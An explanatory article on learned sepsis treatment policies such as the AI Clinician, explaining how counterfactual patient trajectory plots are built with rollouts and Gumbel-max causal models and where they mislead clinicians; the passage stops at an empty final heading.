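# Showing clinicians what a learned treatment policy expects: what plots of counterfactual patient trajectories communicate and where they mislead

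## How a treatment policy is learned from hospital records and drawn as patient trajectories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that learns a rule for making decisions from many past decisions and their results. Applied to hospital records, it produces a treatment policy, which is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state. Doctors have little reason to trust such a rule without an explanation. One way to explain it is to plot how a model predicts a real patient's illness would have progressed if the policy had chosen the treatment.

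Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, printed a plot of this kind for a man in intensive care who later died. It shows his real course alongside five simulated ones, all ending in survival. A clinician who sees the plot has to ask whether the doctors missed a treatment that would have saved him or whether the model is wrong about this patient. Ji and colleagues read his notes and found the predicted survivals not credible. A clinician could not tell this from the plot alone, because of how the simulated courses are generated.

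### Sepsis and its treatment

The model behind the plot deals with sepsis, in which the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs. WHO's *Sepsis* (2024) cites data published in 2020 that put sepsis-related deaths at 11 million, a fifth of all deaths worldwide. Antibiotics treat the infection, but low blood pressure needs separate treatment. For this, doctors mainly use intravenous fluids, which add volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure. When fluids alone cannot keep blood pressure up, the patient has septic shock, which has a hospital mortality of over 40 percent according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020).

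How much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when, is still unsettled. The international guideline from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. It also suggests starting with fluid and adding vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, though it rates the evidence for that order as very low certainty. If circulation is still poor after the initial volume, it suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital.

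The decisions also depend on one another over time. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* that a clinician may give one treatment, see little effect and switch to another, so the final outcome results from the whole series and cannot be attributed to any single choice. Reinforcement learning suits this problem because it scores sequences of decisions.

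### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built from the records of patients whom doctors had already treated (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). Its design also illustrates the basic concepts.

The records came from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. Komorowski and colleagues used 17,083 admissions, four fifths of them for training. For each patient, they took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis and divided it into four-hour steps. Forty-eight variables describe the patient at each step, including age, vital signs, laboratory values, and the fluids and vasopressors already received. When a step had several readings of a variable, the researchers either averaged them, as with heart rate, or added them up, as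 with urine output.

No two patients match on 48 variables, so the researchers grouped similar four-hour records with k-means clustering, a method that groups points lying close together. They chose 750 groups, which was enough to separate different kinds of patient. With more than about 1,000, many groups would have held very few records. Each group is a **state**, and after this step the model's only information about a patient at a given moment is the number of the patient's group. Two further states, death and discharge, are absorbing, meaning that a trajectory stops when it enters one of them.

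An **action** is a dose of fluid combined with a dose of vasopressor over four hours. Each drug has five levels, which are zero and four ranges that each contain a quarter of the non-zero doses, so there are 25 possible actions. The top fluid level is any dose above 530 millilitres.

A patient's sequence earns a reward of +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient has died. Blood pressure along the way earns nothing. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) defends this choice by arguing that treatments which improve short-term readings can worsen long-term survival. A discount factor of 0.99 per step makes later rewards count slightly less, so the +100 for survival counts as about 83 when it arrives 18 steps, or three days, later.

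**Transition model.** This is the learned estimate of how likely each next state is, given the present state and treatment. In the AI Clinician it is a table of counts turned into proportions. If N(s, a) is the number of times that doctors gave treatment a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of those times that the patient was in state s′ four hours later, then

T(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

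Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions that they saw fewer than five times, to keep the system to treatments that doctors use reasonably often.

**Policy.** With these parts in place, the computer can look for the policy with the highest expected reward. The value of a state under a policy π is the average reward that follows from it:

V(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states and R(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′. The search method, policy iteration, starts from a random policy, computes the value of every state under it, switches each state to the treatment with the best expected return, and repeats until no switch helps. Values translate roughly into survival. Leaving the discount aside, a value of 60 means an 80 percent chance of survival, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

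The learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. In a second database, of 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals, patients had received vasopressors 17 percent of the time and would have received them 30 percent of the time under the policy. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's median value there at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' own practice. Both values come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would do using records of patients treated under a different one. No patient had received treatment on the system's advice, and in 2019 its developers called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

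Two simplifications affect everything drawn from this model. The first is the four-hour time step, which Komorowski and colleagues concede is "quite coarse" and describe as a trade-off between the data available and the ability to follow sudden changes. A vasopressor takes effect within half an hour, well within a single step. The second is the Markov property, the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state carries some history, because its variables include fluid balance and earlier treatment. But two patients in the same state get the same recommendation even if one is recovering and the other is getting worse. Habli and colleagues warn that a system that ignores earlier states could recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose that go against normal practice.

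The software library econirl distributes a public benchmark based on this design, with 716 states and the same 25 actions. Researchers who use it therefore adopt choices made in 2018, even if they have never worked with the original records.

### Sampling a rollout

A transition model can do more than score a policy. It can also generate imaginary patients. A rollout is a path sampled forward from the transition model under a policy, ignoring what happened to the patient after the starting point. Ji and colleagues, who rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code on 20,090 admissions, sample one like this:

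1. Take a moment in a real patient's record and look up the state the patient was in.
2. Draw a treatment from the policy for that state.
3. Draw the next state at random, using the probabilities that the transition model gives for that state and treatment.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the path reaches an absorbing state or has run for 20 steps, which is 80 hours.

Suppose the transition model gives a 70 percent chance of moving to a milder state, a 25 percent chance of moving to a worse one and a 5 percent chance of going straight to survival. One random draw might move the simulated patient to the milder state, where the policy picks a different dose and the transition model gives different probabilities. In another rollout from the same start, the patient might move to the worse state and never recover. If the policy always picks the same treatment in a given state, these random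 draws cause all the variation among the rollouts.

Five rollouts are therefore a small sample of what the model predicts, and five survivals do not mean that it predicts certain survival. If a patient's predicted chance of survival were 80 percent, all five rollouts would end in survival about one time in three, rising to about six times in ten if the chance were 90 percent. The man in the plot was also not a typical case, because Ji and colleagues looked for patients whose predicted outcomes were far better than their real ones.

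The AI Clinician's developers had used the same procedure to check their transition model. They simulated 2.5 million trajectories under the doctors' own policy and compared the results with the data. Simulated mortality was 22.47 percent against a recorded 22.5 percent, and the average trajectory length was 14.51 steps against 14.42. The agreement is close, but it is between population averages under the treatment doctors actually gave. Plotting a single patient's trajectory under a new policy is a much more demanding use of the same table of counts.

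The five rollouts start from the state of the man who died. They also leave out how he actually responded to treatment afterward, which a clinician would naturally use. Researchers also plot a second kind of simulated path, the conditioned counterfactual, which uses the patient's later course as evidence but requires further causal assumptions. Both kinds are called counterfactual trajectories.

### The parts of the plot

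Ji and colleagues plot the recorded course and the rollouts over the same time steps, for heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, white blood cell count, and the doses of fluid and vasopressor.

| Mark | What it shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Black dotted line | The patient's actual values | Hospital record |
| Black solid line | The median value of the cluster the patient was in | Hospital record, after clustering |
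| Blue dot | The point where the rollouts begin | Chosen by the researchers |
| Five coloured lines | The rollouts, with vital signs drawn as cluster medians | Simulation |
| Green dot | Survival at 90 days | Simulation |
| Red cross | Death within 90 days | Simulation |
| Grey dot | The length limit, reached without discharge | Simulation |
| Red dotted lines | Reference ranges for each measurement | Fixed |

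A rollout is a sequence of cluster numbers. To draw it as a coloured line, the researchers replace each number with the median heart rate or blood pressure of the records in that cluster. A coloured line at a systolic pressure of 110 means that the simulated path has entered a cluster with a median pressure of 110. Strictly speaking, then, the line is not a forecast of this patient's own readings, although it looks like one. The solid black line puts the real patient through the same conversion, so it is the fair comparison for the coloured lines. Where it differs from the dotted line, the clustering has lost information about the patient before any simulation starts.

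The outcome markers, the symbols at the end of each plotted path, also need careful reading. In this plot, a green dot means the model expects the patient to be alive at 90 days and a red cross means it expects death by then, but the path itself covers at most 80 hours. Two of the rollouts for the man who died stop within the first four hours and end in green dots. Those dots represent almost three months of survival, which the model covers in one transition, using a probability estimated from the records, rather than simulating it step by step. A grey dot predicts neither survival nor death.

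### Support and confounding

The plot does not show the support for each line, meaning how often doctors in the data actually gave that treatment to patients in a similar state. In one state that Ji and colleagues examined, the patients were mostly stable, and doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid, just enough to keep the line into the vein open, with no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor dose of 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Of the 632 times this state occurs in the training data, doctors made the most common choice 161 times and the recommended one 6 times.

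A treatment recorded only six times still passes a cut-off of five. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their system does not suggest treatments that were "nearly never taken in real life", and reported that in 513 of the 750 states more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, 5 percent or fewer had. In the replication, Ji and colleagues found 15 states where the figure was 1 percent or less. A rollout that passes through such a state draws its next step from a handful of cases, but its line on the plot looks as solid as any other.

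More records would help with thin support but not with confounding, the distortion that arises when something missing from the model influences both the treatment chosen and the outcome. Ji and colleagues explain it with an imaginary hospital in which every patient is either healthy or sick and doctors treat the sick ones aggressively. In figures invented here for illustration, doctors treat 100 of 1,000 healthy patients and 900 of 1,000 sick ones. Treatment lowers the death rate from 5 to 4 percent among the healthy and from 50 to 40 percent among the sick, yet 364 of the 1,000 treated patients die, compared with 95 of the 1,000 untreated. A model that has no record of who was sick will associate treatment with a higher death rate, and the best policy it can learn is never to treat.

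Something like this has happened with sepsis, where several researchers found that a policy of giving no drugs scored well against current practice on the same evaluation methods that others used to support learned policies. The AI Clinician's developers replied that their method gives weight to patients whose real treatment agreed with the policy under test, so a no-drug policy gets its score from patients who were well enough to need no drugs. If the same bias had shaped the AI Clinician, they argued, it would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This rules out the simplest version of the problem but not subtler ones, because a missing variable can push a recommended dose up as well as down.

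In the imaginary hospital, the remedy is to include sickness in the state so that the model compares sick patients with other sick patients. In a real hospital, the state can include only information that was recorded and that the researchers chose to use. The 2018 paper lists the Elixhauser index, a score of patients' existing illnesses, among its 48 variables, but according to Ji and colleagues, the released code that they ran omits the index and uses the other 47. The man who survived in all five rollouts had lung cancer, one of the illnesses the index counts.

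### Why the policy chose a treatment, and what it expects to follow

Most methods for explaining a learned policy would not have produced this plot. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) observes that explanations in reinforcement learning usually identify what in the current situation leads the program to act, but not what the action is expected to achieve.

In the original AI Clinician paper, the developers took the usual approach of training a separate model to predict when the policy would give each drug, then ranking the variables by how much they helped the prediction. The ranking covers the policy as a whole, and in 2019 they agreed that it "does not provide interpretability at the level of an individual patient". *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes two more precise methods. One cuts a variable's connections into the policy's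 neural network and measures the effect, for instance on the predicted chance of survival. The other shuffles a variable's values across patients to see how often the chosen treatment changes, and it can rank variables for a single state. A clinician might learn from that ranking that blood pressure weighed heavily in a decision to give norepinephrine, but not what the model predicts the norepinephrine will do.

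Plots of rollouts belong to the category that *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls "expected outcomes", which also includes methods that report the probability of reaching a goal within a set number of steps. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in health care, finds that many methods for explaining whole trajectories were designed for synthetic environments and that few work well on noisy clinical tables.

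Such a plot is useful because a clinician can check it against a patient's notes and dispute it. For example, a clinician can check a line that shows a particular man leaving intensive care within four hours, but not an overall policy value of 84.5. *Counterfactual policy introspection using structural causal models* (Oberst, 2019) recommends counterfactual trajectories for this reason. They break an overall estimate of reward into "specific claims about specific trajectories", which people can use to debug the model. The paper describes these trajectories as the model's implicit belief about what would have happened, which can be false even when it is clear.

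## Theory: what a counterfactual trajectory claims about one patient

"What would have happened under the policy" can mean either how patients in this man's state would fare, on average, if the policy chose their treatment from then on, or how the man himself would have fared, given that he in fact died. The rollouts that Ji and colleagues plotted estimate the average for patients like him, but they look like estimates of his own outcome because they are printed next to his recorded death.

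In principle, doctors could answer the question about similar patients by treating many of them and counting the survivors. But nobody can rerun one patient's illness, so an answer about that patient has to rest partly on assumptions that no data can test. The choice of assumptions matters a good deal, because even in a very simple case, the same data are compatible with either a quarter or all of the outcome markers being green.

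### Keeping the patient's bad luck

The two questions can have different answers even before the policy does anything unusual. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed the best-known method for simulating what would have happened to a particular patient. In their slides for the paper, they imagine a patient who arrives with an infection, gets antibiotics and has a drug reaction. His doctors put him on a ventilator, he becomes very agitated, and they sedate him.

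The policy under review would also have started with antibiotics. A rollout draws the next step afresh, so it may show the antibiotics clearing the infection without a drug reaction. The simulated patient then does better than the real one on the same treatment only because of a luckier draw, which is why the slides call a rollout "not a fair comparison". A conditioned counterfactual has to keep the drug reaction, because the real patient had one on the same treatment. It can first differ from the real course at the next step, when the policy would have left out the ventilator.

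This gives readers one way to tell the two kinds of path apart. Rollouts can leave the recorded line immediately, but in Oberst and Sontag's plot of a simulated sepsis patient, all five conditioned counterfactuals follow that line exactly until the policy first chooses a different treatment.

The timing of observed events also helps estimate what would have happened to a patient under different care. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, imagine an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's mammograms. She later dies of breast cancer, and a court wants to know the chance that the scans would have saved her. Simulating many women with full screening and counting the survivors would ignore when she died. A woman who died right after the refusal probably had a more aggressive cancer than one who died two years later, so the scans would have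 been less likely to save her.

### Structural causal models

To make use of what happened, a simulation needs more than a table of transition probabilities. It needs a structural causal model, which writes each outcome as a fixed function of its causes and an unobserved noise term. For a patient's next state, this is

S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t), U(t)),

where S(t) is the state at time t, A(t) the treatment and U(t) the noise. The noise stands for everything else that affects the next few hours, and it does not depend on which treatment the doctors choose. Once the noise has a definite value, nothing is left to chance, and the function gives exactly one next state for each treatment. The same noise can therefore go through the function twice, first with the treatment the patient got and then with the one he did not get.

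The calculation has three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise from the observed trajectory. Keep the noise values that turn the recorded state and treatment into the recorded next state, and discard the others.
2. Replace the doctors' treatment with the policy's and leave the noise alone.
3. Recompute the next state.

For a whole hospital stay, researchers do this at every time step, inferring separate noise for each. Several noise values usually fit the record equally well, so the result is still a probability distribution over paths, and a plot shows a few paths drawn from it. A rollout draws new noise each time instead of inferring it from the record.

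Nobody knows the function f. Many functions reproduce the transition model exactly but give different counterfactual outcomes for the same patient.

### A patient who died on treatment A

Suppose that 60 percent of patients in some state survive on treatment A and 70 percent survive on treatment B, and that both figures are exact. One patient got A and died. What is the chance that B would have saved him?

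With two treatments and two outcomes, the noise can only sort patients into four types. Some would survive on either treatment, some only on A, some only on B and some on neither. The known survival rates tie the sizes of these groups together:

- either + only A = 60 percent
- either + only B = 70 percent
- only B + neither = 40 percent

Since the patient died on A, he is either someone who survives only on B or someone who dies on both treatments. Together, these two types make up 40 percent of all patients. The chance that B would have saved him is the share of this group who survive only on B, or (only B) / 40.

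The value is smallest when the "only B" group is as small as possible. On B, 70 percent of patients survive, and at most 60 percent of all patients would survive on both treatments. At least 10 percent must therefore survive only on B, so the minimum is 10/40, or 25 percent. The value is largest when all 40 percent who die on A would survive on B. This is possible because 70 percent survive on B, so the maximum is 40/40, or 100 percent.

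Here are three ways to fill in the groups for 1,000 patients:

| Relation between the treatments | Survive on either | Only on A | Only on B | On neither | Chance that B would have saved a patient who died on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B never kills anyone whom A would have saved | 600 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| A patient's outcome on A reveals nothing about B | 420 | 180 | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| B saves everyone whom A fails | 300 | 300 | 400 | 0 | 100% |

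In every row, 600 patients survive on A and 700 survive on B. A perfect trial of A against B would measure only those two totals, because each patient gets one treatment and nobody sees how he would have done on the other. A bigger trial would not help, since the example already treats the totals as exact. In causal inference terms, the chance that B would have saved this patient is not identified, meaning that the data and stated assumptions do not fix it to a single value.

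The range comes from *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), a paper that dates from 2000. Tian and Pearl derived the tightest limits that experiments and ordinary records allow for questions of this kind, and found that combining the two sources can narrow the limits.

Measurements taken before treatment can help too, as Kuroki (2012) found in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose a blood test splits the patients into equal halves. In the positive half, 30 percent survive on A and 40 percent on B. In the negative half, 90 percent survive on A and everyone survives on B. The overall rates are still 60 and 70 percent. But of the 400 patients in 1,000 who die on A, 350 are in the positive half, where B can save at most 200. Adding the 50 from the negative half gives 250 out of 400, so the highest possible chance that B would have saved a patient who died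 on A drops from 100 percent to about 63. The lowest stays at 25. A trial that records such a test can therefore give a narrower range than one that only counts deaths, but the test has to predict survival well to make much difference.

### How many green markers

A rollout under B draws survival 70 percent of the time, which matches the middle row of the table. That figure is correct for the next patient in this state, but applying it to the man who died assumes that his death on A is no evidence about how he would have done on B. This assumption is hard to accept, because his death is some reason to think he was sicker than others in the same state.

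The choice of row would visibly change a plot with five paths, even though the survival data behind it would be the same. If the chance that B would have saved him were 25 percent, one or two markers would be green on average, and about one plot in four would have no green markers. At 70 percent, only about one plot in 400 would have none. At 100 percent, all five markers would always be green.

Checking the average outcome does not help to choose between the rows either. Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging conditioned counterfactuals over all the patients on record gives the same expected reward as rollouts. In the example, both rows leave 700 of the 1,000 patients alive on B. In the top row, B saves 100 of the 400 who died on A and loses none of the 600 who survived. In the bottom row, B saves all 400 but loses 300 of the 600. Someone who followed a large group of patients on B and found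 70 percent alive would have confirmed the transition model but learned nothing about which patients B had saved.

### Counterfactual stability

One natural way to get a single answer is to assume that the better treatment never harms anyone, which Pearl calls monotonicity. In the example, this means that nobody survives only on A, so the top row applies and the answer is 25 percent. But monotonicity works for two outcomes, whereas a patient model has hundreds of states.

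There is even more freedom with more outcomes, as Oberst and Sontag illustrate with four possible next states. The states' probabilities are 25, 25, 30 and 20 percent under the recorded treatment and 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent under the alternative. In one model, the noise is a random number between 0 and 1, and each state covers an interval as long as its probability. The patient went to state 2, so if the intervals start with states 1 and 2, his number lies between 0.25 and 0.5. If states 3 and 4 follow in that order, state 3 covers this range under the alternative, and he would certainly have gone there. If state 4 comes before state 3, he would certainly have gone to state 4. The order does not affect how often any state occurs, so it cannot be inferred from the data.

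Of these two answers, state 3 is the strange one. The alternative treatment makes state 3 less likely than before and leaves state 2 as likely as it was, so it is odd that the switch should move the patient from 2 to 3. Oberst and Sontag introduced an assumption, counterfactual stability, to exclude such cases. Let p(i) be the probability of state i under the recorded treatment and p′(i) its probability under the alternative. If the patient went to state i, he could have gone to some other state j only if

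p′(j) / p(j) > p′(i) / p(i).

The outcome can change to j only if switching treatment multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of the observed outcome. The ratio is 1 for state 2, about 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so stability rules out a move to state 3 but allows one to state 4.

Stability also determines the chance that B would have saved the man who died on A. Switching from A to B multiplies the probability of death by 0.75 and the probability of survival by about 1.17. Under stability, B could therefore have saved him, but this comparison alone does not determine how likely that was. We also need to consider the patients who survived on A. Because the switch favours survival, stability implies that they would all have survived on B too. No patient therefore survives only on A, and the chance that B would have saved the man who died is 25 percent.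 Oberst and Sontag prove that the same holds for any two treatments with two outcomes, where stability always implies monotonicity.

### The Gumbel-max model

With more than two outcomes, stability does not by itself give a number, so Oberst and Sontag chose a specific function that satisfies it. For every possible next state j, the computer draws a noise value g(j) from the Gumbel distribution, which one can sample by taking a random number u between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). The patient goes to the state with the highest total of

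log p(j) + g(j).

This picks each state with exactly the probability in the transition model. To simulate what would have happened under another treatment, the computer keeps the noise values and replaces p with p′. The simplest way to infer the noise is to draw many sets of values and keep only the sets that produce the recorded state.

For the man who died on A, only the gap between the noise for death and the noise for survival matters. He died, so the gap must be larger than log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which happens in 40 percent of all draws. On B, he would die only if the gap were larger than log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which happens in 30 percent of all draws. B would have saved him if the gap is between 0.41 and 0.85, which happens in 10 percent of all draws, or a quarter of those in which he dies on A.

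The Gumbel-max model is convenient because it works with any transition table over discrete states, including one that somebody else has built. Oberst used it this way when he applied his procedure to the AI Clinician's policy. Researchers have since used Gumbel-max widely, partly to search for treatment sequences that would have turned out better. Its convenience and wide use are not evidence that patients' bodies work like a Gumbel-max model. Oberst and Sontag state that the mechanism is "indistinguishable from any other causal mechanism based on data alone". It also can't correct a bad transition model. In their sepsis simulation, the conditioned counterfactuals were about as overoptimistic on average as the rollouts, because both came from the same flawed table.

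### Where stability and Gumbel-max go wrong

Haugh and Singal object that stability can allow outcomes it seems designed to rule out. In their example, an untreated patient has a 20 percent chance of a bad outcome, 30 percent of a better one and 50 percent of the best. With treatment, the chances are 20, 20 and 60 percent. Suppose an untreated patient had the better outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Stability still allows that this patient would have had the bad outcome if treated, because treatment lowers the chance of the better outcome by a third and leaves the chance of the bad one unchanged. Whether stability is a suitable assumption depends on the disease and the treatment, so someone with medical knowledge has to justify it.

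Even where stability is a reasonable assumption, a plot made with Gumbel-max also depends on the choice of Gumbel-max over other stable models. In 2019, Oberst and Sontag did not know whether any other model both satisfied stability and fitted every transition table. Haugh and Singal later showed that Gumbel-max is not the only model that satisfies stability.

That choice can produce odd probabilities. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives an example with three states. (A Markov decision process is a set of states and treatments with a transition model and rewards.) From state 0, the next state is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, and the patient goes to state 1. The question is where he would have gone if he had started in state 1, where the probabilities are 40 percent for state 0 and 60 percent for state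 2. His actual move gives no reason to shift these probabilities towards either state, since both were equally likely from state 0 and neither happened. Gumbel-max still shifts them to 35 and 65 percent because of the way it handles the noise.

Over a long path, the record can stop influencing the simulation altogether. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that this happens whenever the simulated patient and the real one have no possible next state in common. Gumbel-max then returns the plain transition probabilities for that step, as a rollout would. A simulated patient who recovers while the real one deteriorates may well reach such a point. The plotted line would look the same before and after that point, although only the earlier part used the real patient's course as evidence.

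Kazemi and colleagues propose removing treatments that lead the simulated patient into states where the record has no influence. This rule can exclude the treatment sequence with the highest expected reward, and a strict version may allow almost no departure from what really happened. With a looser version, they found sequences at or near the best reward in a grid world, an epidemic model and a sepsis model.

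### Reporting a range

The alternative to choosing one causal model is to consider all of them. For the man who died on A, that meant trying every division of patients into four types that matches the survival rates. Lally and colleagues do the same for a full patient model, where a "type" lists the state the patient would move to next from every state under every treatment. With the AI Clinician's 752 states and 25 treatments, there are 752 to the power of 18,800 types. Earlier methods had to search through mixtures of these types, which is infeasible at that size.

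Lally and colleagues proved that no search is necessary. Let q be the probability, under the recorded treatment, of what actually happened, and let p be the probability of some outcome from another state or under another treatment. Across all compatible causal models, the chance that this patient would have had that outcome lies between

max(0, (p + q − 1) / q) and min(1, p / q).

With q = 0.4 for death on A and p = 0.7 for survival on B, the formula again gives a range of 25 to 100 percent. It also shows the problem with a Gumbel-max path that the patient's record no longer constrains. If the real patient's last move had a 40 percent probability, and the simulated patient has a 70 percent chance of reaching some state that the real one could not have reached, Gumbel-max gives 70 percent, although the compatible models still allow anything from 25 to 100 percent.

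In their main method, Lally and colleagues narrow the range with two assumptions: stability, applied to the recorded step, and their own counterfactual monotonicity, which differs from Pearl's monotonicity. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the outcome that occurred cannot become less likely than the transition model gives, and possible outcomes that did not occur cannot become more likely. The man who died on A could have survived, so his chance of survival on B cannot exceed the transition model's 70 percent. The range becomes 25 percent, the Gumbel-max answer, to 70 percent, the rollout's answer.

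Assuming only stability at the recorded step would have left this range at 25 to 100, because that assumption places no limit on the patients who survived on A. Either assumption can be dropped if a domain expert thinks it is false.

### Adding uncertainty about the probabilities

These ranges assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly, but hospital data only provide estimates. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti extended the method to probabilities estimated from a limited number of trajectories in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (October 2026). They put a confidence interval around each transition probability, then take the lowest and highest answers across all probabilities in those intervals and all compatible causal models.

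Suppose the survival rates are modestly uncertain, between 55 and 65 percent on A and between 65 and 75 percent on B. Both could then be 65 percent, so B might have saved none of the patients who died on A. Without further assumptions, the range for the chance that B would have saved the man who died grows from 25 to 100 percent to 0 to 100 percent.

More data shrink only part of this uncertainty. In GridWorld, a toy problem in which a program steers across a grid towards a goal, Lally and colleagues computed average lower and upper limits on the reward under a better policy. The limits were 183 and 398 from 10,000 simulated paths, 241 and 389 from a million paths, and 249 and 387 with the true probabilities, which remove sampling error. The remaining gap comes from not knowing the causal model. The AI Clinician's developers had to learn a much larger table from far fewer than a million admissions.

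### What relying on one model can cost

Lally and colleagues also tested what happens when someone uses Gumbel-max to choose treatments and Gumbel-max is wrong. In the 2026 paper, they learned the probabilities from 100,000 simulated paths and took 100 recorded paths in each test problem. For each recorded path, they chose one policy by maximising the worst-case reward over their full range and another by using ranges from Gumbel-max alone. They scored both policies under the worst causal model compatible with the true probabilities. Higher scores are better, and the figures after the ± sign show the spread across recorded paths.

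| Test problem | Policy from the full range | Policy from Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, reliable moves | 283 ± 104 | 227 ± 233 |
| GridWorld, unreliable moves | −21.9 ± 139 | −56.6 ± 165 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.6 ± 18.5 | −4.80 ± 49.5 |
| Aircraft | −24.6 ± 344 | −78.3 ± 408 |

The result is clearest in Frozen Lake, another small navigation problem. In Aircraft, the spread is several times the difference between the two averages, so that comparison is weak evidence. The test also favors the full-range policies, because Lally and colleagues built them to do well in the worst case and then scored them on that case. It measures how much a wrong causal model could hurt performance, but not how often Gumbel-max is wrong.

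The table leaves out sepsis, the problem closest to medicine, because Lally and colleagues found that the Gumbel-max calculations would have taken too long. Their 2025 paper did include a sepsis model, but it treated the transition probabilities as known. In that model, the average worst-case value was 1,660 for the full-range policies and −85.4 for Gumbel-max, again with a large spread (1,010 and 2,860, respectively).

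It is also fair to compare policies by their average result instead of their worst case. In the same paper, Lally and colleagues averaged results over many compatible models for a simulated sepsis patient whose recorded course ended in catastrophe. The Gumbel-max policy did better than theirs on average, although neither reliably improved on the recorded course.

### The case for a single number

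The main defence of a single estimate is that an honest range is often too wide to use. A clinician learns little from being told that the chance another treatment would have saved the patient is between 25 and 100 percent. The range can also widen over time. If survival depended on three steps in a row, each with a range of 25 to 100 percent, the range for all three together could run from under 2 percent to 100 percent. Lally and colleagues give this as their reason for adding assumptions, even though they aim to avoid relying on one causal model.

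The ranges are sometimes narrower. With no added assumptions, the range for a single transition averaged 14 percentage points in the 2025 sepsis model and 65 points in GridWorld with unreliable moves. These averages probably include many unlikely transitions, which have little room to vary, so the range for the patient's survival could be much wider. Adding both of Lally and colleagues' assumptions reduced the averages only to 13.8 and 55 points. Assumptions of this kind therefore still allow a range of answers, and Gumbel-max gives a single figure mainly because it commits to one model.

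There are options between a single number and a range too wide to be useful. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) finds that assuming stability, or a form of monotonicity, can often make the limits much tighter, but it recommends neither as a default. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to tighten the limits using incomplete knowledge of what causes what. For the man who died on A, the useful medical question is whether B could kill someone who would have survived on A, perhaps through a drug reaction. If doctors are confident that it could not, 25 percent is the right answer and no longer arbitrary. If they think it could, 25 percent is only the lowest possible value.

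The precision a plot needs also depends on its purpose. A rough estimate may be good enough for choosing which patients' notes an expert should read, which is the use Oberst and Sontag intended. It is a weaker basis for telling a clinician that a particular patient would have lived.

A range can also appear on a plot. For one simulated sepsis patient, Lally and colleagues drew paths from an unfavourable causal model within their range and showed what share had recovered, died or remained in treatment at each step. If most paths end in recovery even under a model chosen to make the policy look bad, the causal assumptions cannot have produced the good result, though the transition model still could have. All of these ranges also assume that there is no confounding, which Lally and colleagues leave to future work, so the whole range could be wrong for the man with lung cancer.

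## Demonstrations: algorithms that search for a better treatment sequence

The plots so far show what might have happened if a policy had made every decision. A clinician reviewing a death may only want to know which decision should have been different. To help answer this, several groups have built algorithms that take a patient's record, search for a few treatment changes that lead to a better outcome in the model, and present the result as a counterfactual trajectory. The search cannot establish that the doctors made a mistake where it changed the treatment.

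### Changing at most k treatments

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, set out the basic problem. Let a(t) be the recorded treatment at step t and a′(t) the treatment in the simulation. The algorithm looks for the policy that will

maximise the average total reward, subject to a′(t) ≠ a(t) at no more than k steps.

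The average is taken over counterfactual trajectories that a Gumbel-max model generates conditioned on the real patient's recorded trajectory, so the random factors affecting the simulated patient are consistent with what happened to the real one. With 20 steps and at most k = 3 changes, at least 17 treatments stay as recorded.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step. For every state, it computes the best average reward still available with r steps left and c changes still allowed. It compares two options:

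- keep the recorded treatment and continue with c changes
- switch to the best alternative and continue with c − 1 changes

Once c reaches zero, the simulation must follow the record to the end. Because the simulated patient's next state is uncertain, the best time to use a change can depend on how that patient is doing. Two paths from the same search may therefore differ from the record at different steps.

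The search can never return an average outcome below the recorded one, because it can always leave the treatments unchanged, which reproduces the record exactly. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore caution that the improvement in all their synthetic test cases is no surprise. The method produces a plot with a better ending whenever one exists under the model, however small or doubtful the gain.

### A demonstration on therapy records

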